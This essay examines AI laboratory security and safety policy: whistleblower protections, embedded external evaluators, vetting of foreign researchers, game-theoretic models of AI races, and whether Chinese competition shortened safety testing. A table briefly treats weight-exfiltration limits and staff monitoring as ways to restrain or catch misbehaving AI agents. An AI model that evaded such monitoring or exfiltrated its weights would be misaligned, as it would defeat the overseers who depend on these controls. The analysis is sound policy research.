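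With most secrets, a Chinese rival's gain is the leading American developer's loss. A method that only made models safer would be an exception, because Chinese open-weight models spread around the world and Americans would benefit if those models were harder to misuse. But few methods make a model safer without also making it more useful.

### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, lets some employees report concerns despite company secrecy. Developers may not forbid or punish reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths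 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance would have to rely on more general laws. They don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Had the law existed in 2023, it might have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner for his memo to OpenAI's board, if he could show that weak security created a danger of this kind. It would not have protected him for sharing a document with outside researchers, which is the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him.

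Reporting to officials in confidence is a sensible compromise with security. An official who receives a report could leak it, but that risk is far smaller than the risk of publishing it. SB 53 takes a similar approach to the safety documents that companies have to publish. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken their security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

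### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Embedding evaluators is another compromise, because it lets a few outsiders see what the public can't. Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

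Evaluators want this access because they can miss a great deal without it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They distinguish three levels of access:

- AL1 lets evaluators question the model and gives them minimal information about it.
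- AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and substantial information.
- AL3 gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

More access makes evaluators less likely to overlook a dangerous ability. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without more access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

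Each level of access also gives evaluators more information that could leak. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also pass on know-how unintentionally. METR's review of four companies gave it access to the models' raw reasoning traces, the outputs most valuable for distillation. An intruder who breached a single non-profit might therefore find secrets from several frontier laboratories.

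Two incidents at METR suggest that the danger is real. METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys in March, after a researcher left an application exposed to the internet. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, though the key worked only for public models. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally put some output from sensitive models in a database that an outsider could have reached through a software bug. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR believes the hackers did not. It has since hired a head of security.

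Laboratories can reduce the risk without giving up the evaluations. Charnock and colleagues recommend software that lets evaluators study a model's internal workings without receiving its weights, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and reading rooms for sensitive documents. Evaluators who use the laboratory's offices and computers also have less reason to keep its secrets on their own computers. METR keeps its most sensitive information separate, so most of its researchers never handle it.

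The harder problem is who decides what evaluators may publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. METR may say that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on the redacted material. In March, METR went further and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions after reading an unredacted risk report, according to its review of that report. Readers can therefore know when they are missing something important, but not what it is.

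*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close socially to AI company staff and too easy for Anthropic to dismiss. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal powers that METR lacks. The criticism is fair, but it supports giving evaluators legal authority and more staff rather than less access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The company plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support them.

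### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Efforts to keep out spies can also drive away people a laboratory needs. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2019 as a sample of top researchers. Of those working at American institutions, 27 percent had earned their first degree in China and 31 percent in the United States. The 38 percent that Yusuf Mahmood cites appears to come from a later edition of the same survey. According to Just Security, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The frontier laboratories don't publish their own figures.

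The case for caution is serious. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese economic espionage and describes how talent plans have recruited engineers at American companies. Two of his examples, Xiaoqing Zheng of General Electric and Xiaorong You of Coca-Cola, were convicted. In a January 2026 letter about Chinese scientists at American national laboratories, senators argued that Beijing can compel even people with no government ties to hand over what they have learned (The Washington Times, 2026). A background check before hiring would not reveal pressure that began later.

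The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute Chinese espionage and trade-secret theft, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 with hiding such ties and dropped the case a year later. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him.

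C4ISRNET (2026) reports that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. Sheehan and Zhuang say more cautiously that many of the cases collapsed. Some succeeded, including the one against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who lied about his part in a Chinese talent plan. Lieber is American-born, so screening by nationality would have missed him. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said that he had found no bias in its decisions but that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

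The effects went beyond the people charged. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some Chinese engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their or their friends' devices.

Most Chinese-educated researchers stayed in the United States anyway. Of the 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang identified at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the country in 2025 and ten had gone to work for Chinese institutions. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. There is no evidence that suspicion drove him out, but his career shows that China can gain more from one researcher who leaves openly than from many stolen documents. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that a growing number of talented researchers are choosing not to leave China at all, though better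 opportunities there may explain that.

Broad suspicion is also a poor way to find spies, because there are so few of them. Suppose that a share *b* of a laboratory's staff are spies, and that a check detects a share *s* of spies but wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. The probability that a flagged person is a spy is

$$P(\text{spy} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If a laboratory had two spies among 1,000 employees, a check that detects 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of other people would flag about 50 innocent employees, and only about 3 percent of those flagged would be spies. If the laboratory checked only the 100 people who could copy the weights, it would wrongly flag about five. These numbers are invented, but real spies are probably rare enough that most people flagged would be innocent.

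Just Security recommends this kind of graded vetting. Most employees would need only a simple check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models would face questions about travel, money and contacts abroad, and the few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Safety work would still suffer, because export rules are so strict for Chinese nationals that Just Security expects laboratories to exclude them from some tests of whether models can help build weapons. These tests are among the most important for safety.

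### Which measures serve both aims

Protecting the model itself mostly helps both security and AI safety, but restricting knowledge about the model usually improves security in ways that hinder safety. How much it hinders safety depends on who is still allowed access to that knowledge.

| Measure | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights out | Stops most thefts of a whole model | Also restrains an AI system |
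| Monitoring of staff and AI agents | Helps catch insiders | Reveals misbehaving agents, but may expose whistleblowers |
| Vetting graded by access | Concentrates on the most dangerous positions | Keeps most foreign researchers at work |
| Embedded evaluators | Adds a few insiders and another target for hackers | Gives outsiders a way to check the company's claims |
| Separating teams to protect algorithmic secrets | Limits what one spy can learn | Hides training methods from safety staff |
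| Redacting risk reports | Keeps useful details from rivals | Leaves the public dependent on a few readers |
| Excluding people by nationality | Misses spies of other nationalities | Loses researchers, including safety staff |

Embedding evaluators in a laboratory looks worth the security risk, at least while they are few and work on the laboratory's own systems. Excluding staff by nationality looks like the worst measure, because it gives up a large part of the workforce and an intelligence service can get around it by recruiting someone of another nationality.

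The logs that would reveal an employee copying secrets for China would also reveal one preparing a report for California's attorney general, so monitoring needs a safeguard. A laboratory could let its security staff search for large transfers and unusual access but bar them from trying to identify who wrote a protected report.

Separating teams is the hardest case because it does the most to protect algorithmic secrets when AI is close to doing AI research by itself, which is also when safety staff most need to know how the models are trained. A laboratory could let a small safety team see everything, but foreign spies would then have good reason to recruit the team's members, who would therefore need the closest vetting in the company.

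## What mathematical models of races predict

Security measures protect a lead, and the case for staying ahead rests on the assumption that a developer with a lead will be more careful. Researchers have examined that assumption with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models can't forecast what OpenAI or Beijing will do, but researchers can use them to find the conditions under which a lead makes anyone safer, and in some models a lead increases the risk.

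### The gap and the grudge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

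Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore cuts corners when

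$$s - \Delta > (1-e)\,s, \quad \text{that is, when } s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap Δ is larger than the enmity *e*.

| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Theft halves the gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
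| Enmity then halves | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The risk in the formula depends only on the ratio of enmity to the lead, so the formula supports protecting a lead and reducing enmity equally. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the two effects would cancel and the risk would stay at 50 percent.

A gap of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none. The gap can therefore be read as the lead divided by the time that full safety would take. If full safety takes one to two years, as Amodei hopes, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.25 to 0.5. At full enmity, this gives a risk of disaster of 50 to 75 percent. The model assumes that an AI built without precautions always ends in disaster, so these figures are not forecasts.

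With more than two teams, safety depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. The two leading laboratories are both American, so if each company is a team, keeping Chinese companies further behind does not improve safety. The argument for a national lead works only if each country behaves as one team.

### What spies find out

Spies can also learn how far a rival has got without taking anything useful. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

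| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When every team knows every team's capability, any close race becomes dangerous. Spying that reveals a close race between bitter rivals can therefore raise the risk even if nobody steals a secret. With less enmity and less difference in skill, it can lower the risk.

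These results depend on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. In the main example, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the main effect is that weak states learn they have little to gain from rushing.

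Their historical example of harmful secrecy is the missile-gap scare. Khrushchev encouraged it in 1957 by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up, but they hurried instead. Accurate spying could have calmed them. The first atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they had become secretive and less cautious.

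Luck also changes what a thief gains. In the original model, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety, where *e* is enmity. With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the payoff is 0.4. If the follower steals enough to halve the gap, its payoff falls to 0.2, because it still loses and the leader takes more risk in response. Theft therefore benefits the thief only if it puts the thief well ahead. But if luck matters enough for both sides to stay careful, every stolen advance improves the thief's chances of winning.

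### When a gap is worse than a tie

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, uses a different model, in which two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states, and waiting eventually makes the technology safe.

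Stafford and colleagues find that a follower with little chance of winning, or little hostility towards the leader, tends to wait. In that case, as in the 2013 model, the race becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up. But a very hostile follower will gamble on inferior technology immediately if it might still win. If this follower caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so the race would become less dangerous.

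Theft could therefore raise or lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues expect a world without secrets to calm some hostile rivals by making them equals. It would also make hopeless followers able to compete, and it would encourage a state with a temporary advantage to use it quickly.

Partial improvements in safety can also backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage. Reducing the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

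Lower enmity never makes the outcome worse in this model, the 2013 model, or the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. This result is more robust than any of the models' results about leads.

A leader can also use its knowledge to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower. Theft would weaken such a pact, since a follower that can steal the discoveries has less reason to give up the dangerous technology in exchange for them.

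### Rivals who can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time, in a race with no finish line. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

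The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

- If λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- If λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If λ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still stable, but racing regardless of the danger is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research reached 90 percent of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller dangers would then be enough to sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh study firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

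In the pacing strategy, the leader slows down or pauses while the follower races to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to pace AI while keeping a lead.

Knowing about the rival helps more in this model than in the 2013 one. If firms hide new models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. At some intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Spies who could confirm that a rival had slowed down would make a slowdown easier to maintain, because each side could start racing again if the other cheated.

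### More racers, and open secrets

More teams usually mean more danger. In the first column of the table on information, two ignorant teams face no risk, but by the same formula three would face 33 percent and five would face 60 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race when their number exceeds a critical level, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper's explanation is that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

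*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three laboratories, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that bound all three and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1 percent. Restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less, because the others slow down only partly.

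The difference has two causes. Each laboratory wants the prize for being first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. By Gan's averaged estimate, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then worked out how strong competition must be to explain that share. His figures therefore don't show that competition causes today's pace. Under his formula, delaying arrival to 69 months means cutting research from 50 percent of computing power to about 0.06 percent.

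In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In the 2013 model, however, disaster is certain when hostile teams are level, because a team can still win by cutting corners, which Gan's ideal openness prevents.

Theft could have the same calming effect only if it were instant and every company could steal from every other. If a Chinese company copied American secrets months late, the Americans would still have a prize for being first, and American companies would go on competing with each other.

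### Whether fear of disaster restrains anyone

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when neither is far ahead. At intermediate levels of fear, either both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other, or the leader pauses while the follower races.

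Their variables can be translated into enmity. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*. Rescaling these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, as in the 2013 model, gives

$$e = \frac{W}{1+C}$$

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), raising *C* from 0 to 1 cuts enmity from 1 to 0.5. In the first table, that reduction was enough to offset the effect of the theft. Two governments could therefore become safer by taking disaster more seriously, even if they still disliked each other.

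*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster makes no difference. The crux is whether one country's restraint lowers the risk. Suppose racing brings a benefit *G* and raises the probability of a disaster that costs *D* from *p*₀ to *p*₁. A country then races when

$$G > (p_1 - p_0)\,D$$

If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the size of *D* doesn't affect the decision. But if holding back makes disaster even slightly less likely, a large enough *D* will stop the race.

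### People playing the race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports results from 338 people who played a race online in pairs. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The risk for a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

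The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played no more safely than those facing 60 percent, and players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe play.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

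The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with roughly 25 percent lower odds of unsafe play, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of unsafe play rose with the lead.

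The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so most people would find it tempting. Only the player who chose unsafely faced that risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people hold back when a disaster would hurt everyone.

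*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same kind of game and found their strategies more extreme and less varied than people's. That could matter if governments or companies start asking AI for strategic advice.

### Where the assumptions fail

The 2013 model assumes that the race ends when one competitor wins. In AI so far, followers have matched each advance within months, so coming first has been worth less than the model assumes, which should lower enmity. But a follower that catches up can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes everyone less careful, because a state gains less from its own precautions if a rival's carelessness can still harm it. When enmity is 1 and nobody knows their own capability, the level of safety can halve if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

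*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but training from human feedback showed that some don't. If the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow teams down, a follower would gain nothing by giving it up. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the risk would fall from 60 to 30 percent. A careless company can also lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that others discover a team's unsafe methods and refuse to use its product.

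None of the race models described here lets a team choose to steal. One can represent theft by shrinking the gap between teams by hand, as in the first table, but that leaves out how the leader reacts to the risk of theft. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying spying in later work and cite an estimate that it sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A leader that expected to lose its secrets might invest more in security or see less point in building a lead. It might also deploy its AI early, while still ahead, and lose the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide.

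## Whether laboratories take more risk because of China

American AI companies' closest rivals are usually other American companies, though their executives often cite China to explain why they can't slow down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the 2013 race model, only the gap to the nearest rival affected how careful the leader was. To show that China makes laboratories less careful, one has to find something they would have done differently if they were racing only each other.

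### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a laboratory that shortened its tests, weakened its safeguards or brought forward a release soon after a Chinese advance, at a time when no American rival had given it a reason to. Such cases are hard to find because the two kinds of pressure tend to rise together. Suppose a laboratory's lead over its nearest American rival shrinks by Δ*u* months and its lead over the best Chinese model by Δ*c* months. If each lost month leads it to cut *a* or *b* days of testing respectively, the total cut is

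$$\Delta y = a\,\Delta u + b\,\Delta c$$

China matters if *b* is above zero. Clark (2025) estimated in *Questions for the Record*, Anthropic's written answers to a House committee, that DeepSeek's R1 "temporarily narrowed the lead" from 18 months to 6, so Δ*c* is 12. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lead over American rivals shrank by two months in the same period and that testing fell by 12 days. These figures fit equally well with China causing the whole cut (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) and with American rivals causing it (*a* = 6, *b* = 0).

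Telling these apart requires periods in which only one of the leads changed. The months after R1's release don't qualify, because Grok 3 from xAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google all came out within ten weeks of it.

Statements by executives are weaker evidence than dates, but they count for more when they are embarrassing. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make the dangers of AI more acute. A chief executive has more to gain by blaming China than by blaming his own industry's pursuit of money, although the admission also supports Amodei's call for regulation. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei, also blames a race for market share and "investor cash".

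### After DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and that "we will pull up some releases." This is among the plainest statements from an American laboratory that a Chinese model had changed its plans.

Altman didn't say which releases he meant, and OpenAI had planned some of its next releases before R1 appeared. On 17 January he had announced that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, would launch in about two weeks, and it launched on 31 January. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, is a better candidate. OpenAI released it to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February but didn't publish the safety report until 25 February. However, Google had launched an agent with the same name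 and purpose in December, so competition from an American company also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

R1, which was free to use and showed its reasoning, had a more visible effect on what OpenAI offered free users. OpenAI gave them o3-mini, its first reasoning model available without a subscription, and soon showed them more of the model's reasoning. These are ordinary responses to a cheap competitor, and they don't show that OpenAI tested its models less.

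The other companies said less about release dates. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that Meta was still digesting DeepSeek's advances and hoped to adopt some of them. A week later, Sundar Pichai told Google's investors that Gemini models were among the most efficient available. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, calling it experimental, and published a summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. In the launch announcement, Google compared the model with four American models and one Chinese model, R1. This suggests that Google saw American companies as its main competitors, but it doesn't explain why the safety summary was late.

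In an essay that January, Amodei argued that R1 fitted the existing trend of falling costs. Amadori and colleagues quote him as writing that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". But Anthropic asked Congress for tighter chip controls and more government testing. Clark reported that an updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic was using DeepSeek's weak safeguards to advertise its own, so it had a reason to keep its own in place.

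Safeguards against biological misuse also got stricter in the months after R1. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a higher level of protection to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and in July OpenAI did something similar for its ChatGPT agent. This is some evidence against the idea that R1 frightened the companies into taking more risk. But both companies' models were also becoming more capable, so one can't tell whether the new safeguards kept up with the danger.

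OpenAI probably brought forward some releases because of R1, since Altman said it would. No public evidence shows that R1 made any of the four companies cancel a test or remove a safeguard.

### From months of testing to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report was based on eight people familiar with the matter. Staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to look for dangers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with six months for GPT-4, and adds that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help people with biological weapons.

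Accounts of the report differ on which rivals were to blame. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, all American. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) cites competition from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, but it is a short summary of the same report and so adds little evidence that Chinese competition was to blame.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before its launch that May. OpenAI announced the model one day before Google's annual developer conference and eight months before DeepSeek released R1. The newspapers may not have counted the same tests, but if their figures are even roughly comparable, testing had already fallen from about 26 weeks to one before R1 came out, so competition from China can explain very little of the decline.

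OpenAI gave another explanation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times report, says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up. If a company releases *n* models a year and tests them one after another, each can have at most

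$$\frac{52}{n}\ \text{weeks}$$

of testing. A company with one release a month could spend about four weeks on each. This explains why six months was no longer practical, but it doesn't explain why testers had only days, and OpenAI chose how often to release models. The company could also have hired more testers and run the tests in parallel. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the newspaper's story, Obsolete reports, a spokesperson referred it back to the updated framework.

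Outside tests were still short after the alarm about R1 had faded, when one might expect longer ones if fear of DeepSeek had been the cause. In September 2025, Clark told Congress that DeepSeek had released no other major model since R1. That same month, outside testers got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though this model came from a different company, which may have tested it for longer itself. American companies were still releasing new models every few weeks.

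Competition for customers also helps explain the fall in testing time. A business that can switch from GPT to Claude in an afternoon will buy whichever model is better that month, and investors notice when customers switch. China probably explains only a small share of the fall, and perhaps none of it.

### What companies may do if a rival is careless

Several safety frameworks let a company lower its own requirements if a competitor doesn't meet them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. If another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change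 publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's framework covers Critical models, but it allows weaker safeguards rather than none. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

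The clause doesn't mention China, and the idea is older than R1. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The wording had moved from hostile states to competitors in general before DeepSeek became famous. Google's framework, which lets the company match the weaker security of others, is equally general.

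Chinese companies could still be the most likely to trigger OpenAI's clause, because most of their best models are open-weight. A promise to be "more protective" than a model whose refusals anyone can remove demands almost nothing. The condition about overall risk would have to do most of the work, and it depends on whether the two models are substitutes. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model creates a 10 percent chance of some disaster, and a poorly protected American model would independently create another 10 percent. The combined risk is

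$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.9) = 19\%$$

or nearly double. But if the same few people would cause the disaster with whichever model they could get, the second model would add very little. The argument that a careless rival has already done the damage is therefore sound only when the rival's model is about as useful to attackers.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced using the clause. It was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, despite its plan to rewrite it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied that framework to Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for hacking, and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished successor to the framework since then, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive. OpenAI says its separate Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet European law, accompanies the 2025 framework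 rather than replacing it.

The clause suggests that OpenAI expected competitors to be less careful, and perhaps that it wanted the freedom to respond. It isn't evidence that safety actually declined. Some of the pressure OpenAI anticipated may come from China, but given the precedents, R1 is unlikely to be why it wrote the clause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when it replaced its scaling policy. Under the old policy, it had promised to stop training dangerous models if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did.

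Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed that general promise. TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise it would publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks, and recommend stricter measures for the industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

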